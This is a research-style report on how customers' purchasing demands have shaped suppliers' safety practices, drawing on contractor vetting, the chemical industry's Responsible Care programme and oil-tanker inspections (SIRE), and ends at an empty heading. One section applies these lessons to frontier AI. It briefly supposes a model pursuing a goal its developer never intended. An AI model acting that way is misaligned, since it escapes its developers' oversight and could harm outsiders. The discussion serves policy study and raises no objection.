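# Customer requirements as a source of safety standards: precedents from hazardous industries and their bearing on frontier AI

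## How can a customer's requirement change a supplier's safety practice?

A customer-driven safety norm is a safety practice that suppliers adopt because customers make it a condition of buying. It usually goes further than the law requires. Chemical manufacturers, oil companies, airlines, clothing brands and users of cloud computing have all pressed their suppliers this way, with mixed results. Whether the same pressure could work on the companies that build the most capable AI models is a newer and probably harder question.

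A customer has leverage over a supplier's conduct because it can threaten to take its business elsewhere. EU-OSHA (2024), the European Union's workplace safety agency, uses the term "market-based leverage" for a company's use of its economic relationships to improve safety inside other companies in its supply chain. Legal scholars classify such arrangements as private governance, which Vandenbergh (2013), in *Private Environmental Governance*, defined as the pursuit of public ends through private standards, monitoring and enforcement. That definition fits customers only loosely, because a refinery that insists on careful welders is mostly pursuing its own ends, and any public benefit is a by-product.

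### The four steps

Suppose an oil refinery needs a contractor to weld new pipework. Sparks can ignite flammable vapour, so the refinery's managers write into the contract that every crew must include one person whose only job is to watch for fire. They also require the contractor's past injury rate to be below a stated figure. Written requirements like these have to be specific enough that a contractor can fail them.

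The customer can then check the supplier's safety itself before hiring it or buying from it, which is called vetting. The refinery can also rely on certification (a formal statement by an outside body that the contractor meets a written standard) or a third-party audit (an examination by a body that is neither the contractor nor the refinery, though the contractor often pays for it). Several refineries might accept the report of one shared inspection instead of each sending its own people. Checking can also continue long after the hiring. CDC's *New Research Identifies 5 Best Practices for Keeping Contractors Safe* describes how 14 members and partners of the Campbell Institute, a workplace safety research centre, screen their contractors, assess the risks of the particular job, train the workers, watch the work and evaluate it afterwards.

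A contractor that fails is then excluded from the business, and without this sanction the first two steps would only produce paperwork. Huang and Hinze (2006), in *Owner's Role in Construction Safety*, collected data on 59 large building projects, mostly petrochemical plants and factories in the United States. On 88% of them the contract set safety requirements beyond the legal ones, and also on 88% the customer's view of a contractor's safety could decide who got the job. Exclusion was rarely final, since on 95% of the projects a contractor with worrying safety figures could still win the work by showing that it had made major changes to its safety program. This leniency may well help, because a contractor that is excluded for good has no reason to improve.

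*Supply Chain Leverage and Regulating Health and Safety Management in Shipping* (Walters, James and colleagues, 2016) describes much the same three steps, in which powerful customers put requirements in contracts, monitor compliance and threaten to withdraw their business. The fourth step turns one customer's demand into a norm. If a single refinery wants a fire watcher, the contractor can supply one only on that refinery's jobs, or turn the work down. Once most refineries in the region want one, it is simpler to train every crew the same way, and a new contractor that does not will struggle to find work. Customers can also impose their safety requirements on subcontractors, as they did on 92% of Huang and Hinze's projects.

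Customers' other demands often outweigh their safety requirements. *Managing Health and Safety Through the Supply Chain* (Walters, Bhattacharya and Xue, 2011) reports on an earlier review of nearly 200 publications, the vast majority of which found that pressure from customers harmed workers' safety indirectly, typically through demands on price and delivery. Huang and Hinze's projects show how this can happen even among careful buyers. The customer's schedule often determines how many shifts a site works, and sites with two or three shifts had a median injury rate of 2.20, against 1.17 for sites with one. (The rate counts injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 people.) A refinery that requires a fire watcher but also sets a tight deadline for the pipework may therefore make the site more dangerous overall.

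### Self-regulation, law and insurance

Customer requirements are easy to confuse with three other sources of safety rules. Under one of these, industry self-regulation, an association of welding contractors would write a code for its members and discipline those who broke it. The enforcers would be the violators' competitors and colleagues, and the worst penalty is usually expulsion from the association. A refinery that hires a welding contractor has no such reason to be lenient, although it does have a reason to want cheap welding.

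Government regulation binds every contractor, including those whose customers do not care about safety, and the state can fine a firm or close it. Regulation can also protect people who take no part in the market. An insurer promises to pay for certain losses, so it charges a risky contractor more or declines to cover it, but it has no financial interest in preventing losses outside the policy.

Real cases mix all of these. In the United States, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a regulation from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, requires a permit for welding near a hazardous process. It also requires a plant choosing a contractor for work on or near such a process to obtain and evaluate information about the contractor's safety performance, and to evaluate the contractor periodically afterwards. The refinery in the example must therefore look at the welder's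 record, but the rule on selection sets no passing score, so the refinery decides whether to turn a poor performer away.

Most of the customers in Huang and Hinze's study also screened contractors with a rating that American insurers use to adjust premiums for workplace injuries. The screening did not seem to help much. The median injury rate was 1.48 on projects where the customer used the rating and 1.54 on projects where the customer did not.

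Governments sometimes require customers to make demands of their suppliers. Walters, Johnstone and James (2024), in *The challenge of improving work health and safety in global supply chains*, cite rules that let public bodies buy only from suppliers that meet certain labour standards, and a 2017 French law that requires very large companies to map and monitor risks in their supply chains or face civil penalties. When safety improves under such rules, it is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the customer rather than the government.

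### Who would be hurt

A customer has its own reason to demand safety when an accident would hurt the customer. That reason is weaker when the harm would fall on people who are neither the supplier nor its customer.

Suppose a refinery is choosing between two welding contractors. One charges $100,000 and has a 1% chance of starting a fire that does $5 million of damage, so the expected damage is $50,000. The other is more careful and charges $120,000, with a 0.2% chance of the same fire and expected damage of $10,000. If the fire would burn only the refinery, the careful contractor is the better choice, at a total expected cost of $130,000 rather than $150,000. But if the fire would burn only the houses beyond the fence, and nobody could make the refinery pay for them, the refinery would compare only the fees and hire the cheaper contractor, even though the fire would be just as likely and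 do just as much damage. With these figures, the refinery saves money by hiring the cheaper contractor whenever more than half of the damage would fall on outsiders it doesn't have to compensate.

If courts made the refinery compensate its neighbours in full, it would again prefer the careful contractor. But no company can pay out more than it owns and is insured for, so in a large enough disaster the victims bear most of the loss whatever the law provides. Concern for its reputation also gives the refinery some reason to prefer the careful contractor. Walters, Bhattacharya and Xue concluded that even oil companies, which vet tankers strictly, do so mainly to protect themselves and their business.

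Many customers can still impose requirements on suppliers when their motive is weaker because the harm falls on outsiders. Pollution is a standard example of such harm. *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, a 2007 article by Vandenbergh, found that more than half of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors placed environmental requirements on their suppliers. Vandenbergh attributes these requirements to a mix of social, economic and legal incentives. The figure counts the firms that imposed requirements but doesn't measure how much pollution fell.

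Injuries to a supplier's own workers affect the customer indirectly, through higher prices and sometimes lawsuits. According to Huang and Hinze, this is why many American companies began to take an interest in their contractors' safety from the 1980s. Much of the research on customer pressure concerns workers, so it should be applied with some caution to disasters whose victims have no contract with anyone involved.

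### The product and the operation behind it

It also matters whether the requirement covers the product or the supplier's operations, because operations are harder for the customer to check. If the contractor welds the pipe sections in its own yard and delivers them by truck, the refinery can X-ray every joint on arrival without anyone's permission and send back the bad ones. But the X-rays won't show whether the yard keeps its gas cylinders away from the sparks, since a dangerous yard can still produce sound pipes. To find out, the refinery has to get its inspectors into the yard or trust someone who has been inside.

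If a yard that makes pipe for a refinery burns down, the fire hurts the yard's workers and neighbours, while the refinery gets a late delivery. The refinery therefore has little reason to check the yard's safety practices, and no easy way to do so. Requirements on the product tend to protect the customer, while much of what protects outsiders lies in the supplier's operations. There are exceptions, since a badly welded pipe can poison a town, but the pattern holds often enough to be a problem in the case of AI.

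### Why the question arises for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train such models or significantly extend what they can do. Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that these models cause or enable harm on a very large scale, such as many deaths or the collapse of services a society depends on. Criminals or states might use a model to attack power grids or develop a biological weapon, a model might pursue a goal its developer never intended, or thieves might copy a model and strip out its safeguards. In each case, most of the victims would probably be outsiders.

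Developers also sell to enterprise customers, the companies and public bodies that buy AI for their own operations. Banks and hospitals already vet their suppliers for other reasons, and a purchasing department can change its terms faster than a legislature can pass a law. Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous outside audits would let these customers rely on one shared assessment instead of each judging the technology for itself, and that developers who passed would have an advantage in winning contracts. They warn that without audits, careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less. This is a forecast based partly on the effects of auditing in other sectors, and the AI market does not yet work this way.

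One difficulty, which the same paper points out, is that a model can cause harm even if the developer never sells it. A developer's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones, is more like the contractor's yard than the delivered pipe. A bank can check whether the model it rents leaks customer records or writes faulty code, but not how well the developer guards an unreleased model or who inside the company may overrule the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover these matters, though it is unclear whether customers would ever insist on that.

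### What would count as evidence

To find out whether a customer's demand made anyone safer, we need to compare outcomes, such as injuries, spills or break-ins, between suppliers that faced the demand and similar suppliers under the same laws that did not. The number of certificates issued is not enough, because it shows only that suppliers have been through a check.

Certified and uncertified firms are hard to compare, because firms that are already safe may seek certification knowing they will pass easily. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) addresses this problem for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that requires certain procedures but not particular results. The study matched certified American workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries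 changed in each group. Certified workplaces tended to be safer from the start, but certification itself also cut injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%. The effect may differ when a customer demands certification, because a firm that certifies only because a buyer insists may do the minimum.

Huang and Hinze's results are weaker evidence of this kind. Projects where the customer approved the résumés of the contractor's key safety staff had a median injury rate of 1.20, compared with 2.81 on other projects, but those customers were probably careful about safety in other ways, which could also explain the difference. According to OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopedia, robust evidence on the impact of such customer initiatives is sparse.

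The outcome a customer chooses to measure also matters. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found that the injury rate customers commonly use to pick contractors varies almost entirely at random. A contractor with one recorded injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but its true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. Some of the customers in Huang and Hinze's study turned away contractors with a rate above 2, and a small firm could fall on either side of that limit by chance. Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths, so a customer could push the rate down for years without making a fatal explosion any less likely.

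The problem is even worse for catastrophes, because a supplier can take grave risks for a decade without having one. Where disasters are too rare to count, the next best evidence is that suppliers removed hazards, for example by finding and redoing bad welds, fitting fire doors or closing security holes. The comparison is again with suppliers that no customer had pressed.

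## Did customers drive safety in the chemical industry?

Responsible Care is a safety and environmental programme that the chemical industry's trade associations set for their own members. It began in Canada, and companies in 53 countries now follow some version of it, according to Dow's *Responsible Care*. Its founders worried mainly about the public and about new laws, and there is little sign that the buyers of chemicals ever insisted on it. The American Chemistry Council, which runs the US programme, nevertheless calls it "a foremost example of a market-driven program" in *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before*. If customers had driven it, it would be one of the largest precedents for customer pressure anywhere. Customers mattered more in a narrower part of the trade, where chemical companies were themselves the customers.

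### Bhopal and the fear of regulation

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). It is the deadliest industrial accident on record.

Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) trace the Responsible Care programme to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Signing was optional, and several members declined because their lawyers feared that a court might hold the company to it after an accident. The association later made signing a condition of membership because of the Bhopal disaster and a poll that showed widespread public distrust.

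Part of the trouble was that outsiders couldn't tell one chemical company from another. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged Dow by the industry as a whole. Even a careful company therefore had reason to care how its competitors behaved.

The companies did not sell to the public and, according to Moffet and colleagues, had no great fear of consumer boycotts. They feared that distrust would put people off working in the industry and lead to stricter laws. Canada's government was already revising its law on toxic substances.

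The American association adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989, for much the same reasons. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Insurers had also become more willing to refuse cover to anyone who handled chemicals. Customers hardly appear in any of these accounts, so Responsible Care began as industry self-regulation.

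### Codes without penalties

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks), workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. They specified what companies should do but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

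Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox were writing. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may jointly punish one of their own.

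Canada's chemical industry association was somewhat firmer. It asked one company to leave for neglecting the required public outreach. Chief executives also met every quarter to report their progress to one another, which made failure embarrassing. But members that broke the law did not automatically lose their membership. Tioxide was a member in 1995 when it received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation.

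Both associations later added checks by people outside the company. From 1994, Canadian members had to admit a team made up of industry experts, someone from the programme's national advisory panel and a local resident. In 1996, the American association introduced a peer review, in which people from other chemical companies looked at a member's headquarters and plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic note in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) that the review was not an audit and did not identify violations of regulations.

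The programme obliged members to make their safety and environmental policies public. To test this, the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, telephoned 192 members' facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about the policies. Only 58% responded, and of those only 17% answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after peer review began, 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

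In 2002 the American association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, to start in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and must renew every three years. They can certify either to the association's own management standard or to RC14001, which adds Responsible Care's requirements to ISO 14001, a widely used international environmental management standard. According to Kuraray's *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, a member's account of the rules, auditors have to visit only 30% of a company's US sites, including its headquarters, every three years.

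### Members polluted more but may have had fewer accidents

King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals from a government register, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and line of business. The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members.

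The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence with either method that membership helped.

Over the same years the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%, so an association could accurately report a large fall even if its programme had contributed little. Canadian members cut their emissions by 63% between 1992 and 1999, which Moffet and colleagues partly attribute to government reporting rules and legal limits.

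The main difficulty in all these studies is self-selection, which can bias the results in either direction. Companies that were going to clean up anyway may join, much as safe firms seek certification, and make the programme look more effective than it is. But if companies with persistent pollution problems join to get help or deflect criticism, members will look bad even if the programme does them some good.

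Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get round this with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is something that pushes a company towards joining but has no direct effect on the plant whose pollution the researchers are measuring. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they give the example of Dow. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, although nothing else has changed in Louisiana. (The reasoning fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that also makes the Louisiana plant cleaner.)

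Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. In the earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the increase was 7–9% in some calculations and indistinguishable from zero in others. Members did not do better on average in either version.

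King and Lenox offer one possible explanation for why joining a clean-up programme would make a plant dirtier. They suggest that membership makes companies look alike from outside, so a poor performer attracts less scrutiny once it has joined and can put less effort into cutting pollution.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents when they studied 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). Using regulatory pressure over pollution as the instrument, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

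Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe, while an instrument can also correct for hidden ones if its assumptions hold. This could explain the gap between the estimates. But the method that produced the larger estimate also gives a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in process safety accidents and accidents that involved breaches of the codes, which is more than its estimate for all accidents. That is strange, because these accidents should be only a subset of the total, and it makes the size of the effect less credible than its direction.

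The programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment and stop production, so managers have good reason to use whatever they learn about preventing one. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. This explanation, which also applied to the welding contractor's fire, is only a guess here, but it fits both results. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that safety rules may be in every plant's own interest.

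The result also depends on the years studied. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in members' accidents from the programme. The gains may have come early, or other companies may have caught up. The federal process safety rule, which dates from 1992 and applied to members and non-members alike, may have helped them do so.

### Did outside certification help?

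Many critics had blamed the programme's poor results on the lack of outside checks, so the introduction of third-party certification in 2005 was a useful experiment. Li and colleagues compared accidents at members' plants before and after the change, using the trend at other chemical plants to account for other changes over the period. They found no significant effect across 1,460 plants. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), reached the same conclusion.

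This is weaker evidence against certification than it sounds, because it rests on few accidents. The 2014 version uses a federal database, and employers had to report an accident only if it killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. It covers 150 accidents over sixteen years, about 55 of them at members' plants, which had none in 2004 or 2009. Certification could have prevented a sizeable share of such accidents without the study being able to detect the effect. Viswanathan and colleagues, who found that certification to a different standard cut injuries by about 20%, counted ordinary injuries, which are much more common.

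Pollution is easier to study because every plant on the register reports its emissions every year. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. A likely reason is that auditors certify a management system, and a company with sound procedures can still choose modest targets.

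The associations have nonetheless kept and extended certification. Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026) reports that the Canadian association agreed in February 2026 to make the American model its members' only route to certification. The American association now has more than 150 member companies. Its *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a third straight year of record-low injury rates among members' employees and a 24% reduction in the most serious class of process safety accidents.

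Members may well be safer than chemical companies outside the association. According to an article on Chemycal, a regulatory news service, they are three times safer, thanks to Responsible Care. But Li and colleagues' data show that members tend to be larger companies with larger plants, and this simple comparison can't separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which companies join. Hallowell and colleagues also found that the injury rate is mostly chance for a single contractor. Chance matters much less across 150 companies, but a low injury rate still doesn't show that another Bhopal has become less likely.

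### Who rewarded the members?

If customers had cared about Responsible Care, its members should have gained something that other companies did not. Barnett and King looked for such gains in share prices. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, tracking the shares of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the launch.

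Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal were simply fading and found no sign of it. The improvement came because accidents at member companies no longer pulled down the shares of the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think openness explains this, because members had given thousands of plant tours and planned for emergencies with local officials. Yet when an accident happened elsewhere in the industry, members' own shares were no better protected than non-members'. The programme had repaired a reputation that all chemical companies shared, including those that paid nothing towards it. Investors also grew calmer while members' pollution was, if anything, getting worse relative to other companies', though they may have been right to worry less about accidents.

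Members did get some benefits from regulators. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members' plants had fewer planned government inspections than other plants, and possibly more lenient ones. In Canada, some members credited the programme with faster permits, and at least one said its banks had lowered their lending rates.

The evidence that buyers rewarded membership is thin. BASF's Elastocell business supplied car makers, and according to *BASF Is First Company to Achieve RC 14001 Certification*, these customers were so important that BASF considered it imperative to get ISO 14001 certification. BASF added Responsible Care to the certification on its own initiative, because it wanted an outside audit of work it was already doing.

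A Canadian court made a similar choice in 1996 when it approved a settlement that required a polluter, Prospec Chemicals, to certify to ISO 14001, even though the company had already applied to join the association behind Responsible Care. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that outsiders who wanted a certificate preferred one that was not specific to the chemical industry.

SRI Registrar's *Responsible Care* comes closest to saying directly that customers demanded Responsible Care. It mentions that some companies had made the programme's requirements mandatory in their supply chains, but it names none of them, and SRI has an interest in making demand sound strong because it sells certification. Some buyers probably did ask for it. If the practice had been common, though, Moffet and colleagues would probably have discussed it in their long explanation of the programme's success,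 where they mention customers mainly as people who might notice a company's membership.

A buyer would have little reason to take an interest. A car maker gets the same foam from a clean plant as from a dirty one, and it isn't exposed to the plant's pollution. Membership would also have been a poor way to choose between suppliers in Canada, where the association's members already had more than 90% of chemical manufacturing capacity.

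### When chemical companies were the customers

The public seems to hold a chemical company responsible for its products even after they leave the plant. If a hired tanker truck overturns and leaks acid into a river, the newspapers will probably name the company that made the acid. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian association, worried that even a paint or plating company's mistake would lead to headlines about chemicals in general. So the Canadian distribution code required members to ensure, "with due diligence", that their suppliers, distributors and resellers met its minimum standards. Moffet and colleagues call this a very significant departure from traditional industry codes.

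Large chemical companies had real leverage over the smaller firms they traded with. Gunningham (1998), in *Environmental Management Systems and Community Participation*, observes that many of these firms depended on that trade, and that the large companies were contracting out more work to fewer firms. A haulier with special tanks for corrosive liquids, for example, has few uses for them outside the chemical industry. Its customers can also observe much of its operation directly, because the truck and driver come to their loading bay.

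If every chemical company inspected every haulier, the hauliers would spend much of their time with inspectors. The Canadian industry association coordinated a joint evaluation of trucking companies for its members. Cefic, the European association, runs a larger shared scheme called SQAS (Safety and Quality Assessment for Sustainability), in which an independent assessor visits the haulier, works through a standard questionnaire and writes a report. SQAS has no pass mark, so each customer reads the report and decides for itself whether to hire the haulier. This means that the association never has to punish anyone, and a strict customer can ask for more than a lax one.

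Distributors differ slightly because they buy chemicals from the manufacturer and resell them. The manufacturer can threaten to stop selling to them, but carrying out the threat costs it revenue. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian companies grudgingly gave up some sales to customers who fell short of Responsible Care's standards, and struggled with how to reward a salesperson for turning down an unsuitable buyer.

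American distributors adopted their own code, Responsible Distribution, in 1991, and their association requires members to pass checks by an outside verifier. The code is also self-regulation, but backed by the manufacturers' demands. Moffet and colleagues saw the same mixture in Canada, where related industries began to develop similar programmes partly because Responsible Care companies could pressure them and partly to strengthen their own position with government.

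It is harder to say whether any of this prevented spills. Canadian members recorded a marked drop in the number and severity of transport incidents during the 1990s, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much came from checks on hauliers. If members also helped their suppliers and customers to improve, studies comparing members with non-members could understate the effect of Responsible Care. The American codes told members to audit these firms and train them where necessary, and some of them were probably among the non-members in King and Lenox's data.

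Chemical companies now apply the same idea to the firms that sell them raw materials and equipment. Six of them, including BASF, Bayer and Solvay, founded Together for Sustainability in 2011 so that a supplier could share the result of one assessment with all the members. Dozens more companies have since joined. The assessments cover the environment, working conditions and business ethics as well as safety, so explosion risk is only one item among many. Most suppliers begin with a desk assessment, which relies heavily on documents they provide themselves. A factory with good paperwork but a corroded valve could do well on it, and a customer would have to pay for a site visit to check the valve.

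## How did oil companies change the running of tankers?

Oil companies inspect the tankers they hire, and since 1993 they have shared the results through the Ship Inspection Report programme (SIRE). SIRE is probably the clearest example of a customer-driven safety norm in any hazardous industry. There is good evidence that it changed how crews and managers work, and weaker evidence that it prevented accidents.

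In the 1980s much of the tanker fleet passed from the oil companies to independent owners, who increasingly hired their ships out for short periods. Some of these owners were inexperienced or willing to cut spending on safety, according to Grbić, Čulin and Perković's *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* (2018). After a series of serious accidents the public often blamed the company whose oil was on board, so oil companies began to check ships before hiring them. Their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), set up the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) so that companies could use one another's inspections.

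### From the inspector's visit to the decision to hire

An inspection starts when an OCIMF member appoints an inspector to visit a tanker. Because a customer makes the appointment, the tanker's owner is less able to choose a lenient inspector. According to Stashower's *SIRE Inspections*, a set of slides by a working inspector, inspectors must hold a captain's or chief engineer's licence and have served at least two years as a senior officer on tankers or gas carriers. OCIMF trains them, requires several accompanied inspections and audits them every three years.

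The inspector then works through a questionnaire that OCIMF publishes in advance. The version that Grbić and colleagues studied had 282 items for an oil tanker, including crew qualifications, firefighting equipment, mooring ropes and cargo pumps, and the visit took about ten hours. The inspector marked each question "yes", "no", "not seen" or "not applicable", and had to explain every "no" or "not seen" in a written observation.

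Some SIRE questions go further than the rules that bind every ship. Stashower gives the example of electrical insulation. If a ship's wiring is poorly insulated, current can leak into the hull, which is dangerous near flammable vapour. Classification societies, the private bodies that survey and certify ships, typically accept a resistance of 1–2 megohms between the wiring and the hull, but SIRE's minimum is 5. An inspector can therefore record an observation against a ship that is legal. The owner doesn't have to act on the observation, but oil companies can hire a different ship because of it.

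Before anyone else sees the report, the ship's operator can reply to each observation. One inspector noticed that the treads on half of a gangway were upside down. The operator thanked the inspector and turned that half over. Another operator objected to an observation about its officers' training on electronic charts, because that training would not become compulsory until 2012. Buyers of the report can read both the observation and the reply.

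The finished report goes into OCIMF's database. Members, oil terminals and port authorities can buy it for a small fee, and government inspectors can read it free. According to OCIMF's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), inspectors inspected 10,039 ships a total of 24,447 times in 2025, and users bought 181,523 reports, about seven for every inspection.

Like the SQAS scheme for chemical hauliers, SIRE has no pass mark. Each oil company combines the report with other information, such as the ship's history and its record in government inspections, before it decides whether to hire the ship.

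Walters and colleagues, in their 2016 study of shipping, report that an operator with one badly run ship may lose business for its entire fleet. An operator with twenty tankers could therefore lose twenty times the income of its worst ship by neglecting it. Customers have reason to exclude the whole fleet, because a neglected ship is often a sign of trouble in the office that manages it.

OCIMF has a separate programme for tanker operators, Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA). Each operator grades its own safety management against performance indicators and lets potential customers see the result. By the end of 2025, 2,106 operators had published an assessment. Self-grading is a weakness, but customers can compare an operator's assessment with what inspectors find aboard its ships.

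Other cargo owners have copied parts of this arrangement. The chemical industry funds the Chemical Distribution Institute (CDI), which inspects chemical tankers in much the same way, and RightShip vets ships that carry dry cargoes such as coal and iron ore. Customers in the dry trades seem to apply less pressure. A tanker manager told Walters and colleagues that the customers of dry bulk carriers "don't get excited about safety", even though those ships are probably weaker in construction.

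### The *Erika* and the cost of careless vetting

Most victims of an oil spill are outsiders, such as fishermen and the owners of seaside hotels. The refinery in the welding example had little reason to protect people beyond its fence unless it had to pay for harm to them. Oil companies have more reason to protect outsiders, because the public and the courts sometimes hold them responsible for the ships they hire. Walters and colleagues say the companies vet ships partly so they can prove they took care if an accident happens. The *Erika* case shows what can happen to a company that can't prove it took care.

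The French oil company Total chartered the *Erika*, a tanker built in 1975, to carry 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Livorno. The ship broke up in a storm and sank off Brittany on 12 December 1999. About 20,000 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted some 400 km of coast, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Erika* (2012). The owner was a Maltese company with few obvious resources besides the ship, and separate firms handled its hiring and maintenance.

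Total had vetted the *Erika*, but the approval had expired before the voyage. Blank Rome's *Erika Process*, a law firm's account of the 2010 appeal, adds that Total broke its own rules on the age and technical condition of the tankers it hired. According to the English digest in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the courts thought proper vetting would have shown that the ship was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy periods and had defects that should have made Total suspect worse ones.

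The trial court and the Paris Court of Appeal both convicted Total of causing pollution. The fine was only €375,000, as Leblond (2010) reported in *French court upholds Total liability in Erika oil spill*. Compensation was the larger question. A 1992 international convention directs most claims for oil pollution to the shipowner and protects the charterer, unless the charterer acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result. The appeal court found that Total had only been negligent, so it upheld the conviction but exempted the company from civil damages.

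On 25 September 2012 the Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court, upheld Total's conviction and removed its exemption, holding that its conduct did amount to recklessness. Gard's *A sea change* explains that none of the four convicted defendants could rely on the convention's protection. Besides Total, they were the certifying body, RINA, and the managers of the companies that owned and maintained the ship. The court kept the damages that the appeal court had set, according to IOPC Funds (2013), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. Blank Rome puts these damages at about €200 million, but Total had already paid €170 million voluntarily. The ruling therefore probably mattered more as a warning to other oil companies than for the money it required Total to pay.

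The judgments came too late to explain why oil companies set up SIRE, but they suggest that the fear of liability was reasonable and that vetting rules achieve little if a company ignores them when it needs a ship. Because Total's guilt rested on how it carried out checks it had chosen to make, a very cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise fewer checks. In practice, however, oil companies seem to have responded to the risk of liability by checking more.

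### Tankers and container ships

To find out whether customers influenced life on board, Walters and colleagues interviewed about 130 seafarers while sailing with them on nine ships. Four were oil tankers, four were chemical tankers and one carried containers and cars. They also interviewed 31 managers ashore at the five companies that ran the ships.

A large majority of the tankers' seafarers thought that the oil companies' inspections improved safety management. One captain listed the inspections by governments, ports and insurers and concluded that "ships are safer due to Oil Majors". Another found the oil companies' inspectors more organised and thorough than the government's. A crewman in the engine room knew that the company would be in trouble if the ship did badly, so evidently crew well below officer rank felt the pressure too.

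Managers rewrote their companies' safety procedures whenever the oil companies changed their questions. One manager said that even terminals and customers outside the group of large oil companies wanted ships that had been through the group's inspections. An owner then cannot avoid the requirement by switching customers.

The container ship's customers, by contrast, looked at the holds, the cleanliness and the lashings that secured their goods, and mostly took no interest in the crew's safety. A ship might carry goods for many customers on one voyage, and few of them had much influence over it. They also had less to fear, since losing a container of shoes is unlikely to ruin the reputation of the company that made them. The crew remembered one exception, a large retailer that had examined living and working conditions on board.

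The container ship was still well run. Its crew mainly credited the Swedish maritime authority, under whose flag it sailed, and strict government inspections in North Atlantic ports. Because governments published the results, managers could lose business over a bad record even if no customer ever inspected the ship. Tankers are heavily regulated too, and many of SIRE's requirements elaborate on existing international rules. Walters and colleagues therefore concluded that customer pressure works best alongside government enforcement.

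The comparison rests on a single container ship, and all the companies considered themselves among the better ones in the industry. The interviews covered what people thought drove safety management and did not measure accidents. Some seafarers complained that inspections brought extra paperwork with little connection to good seamanship. A crew that keeps excellent records for the oil companies might be no better at avoiding a collision.

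### Did vetting prevent losses?

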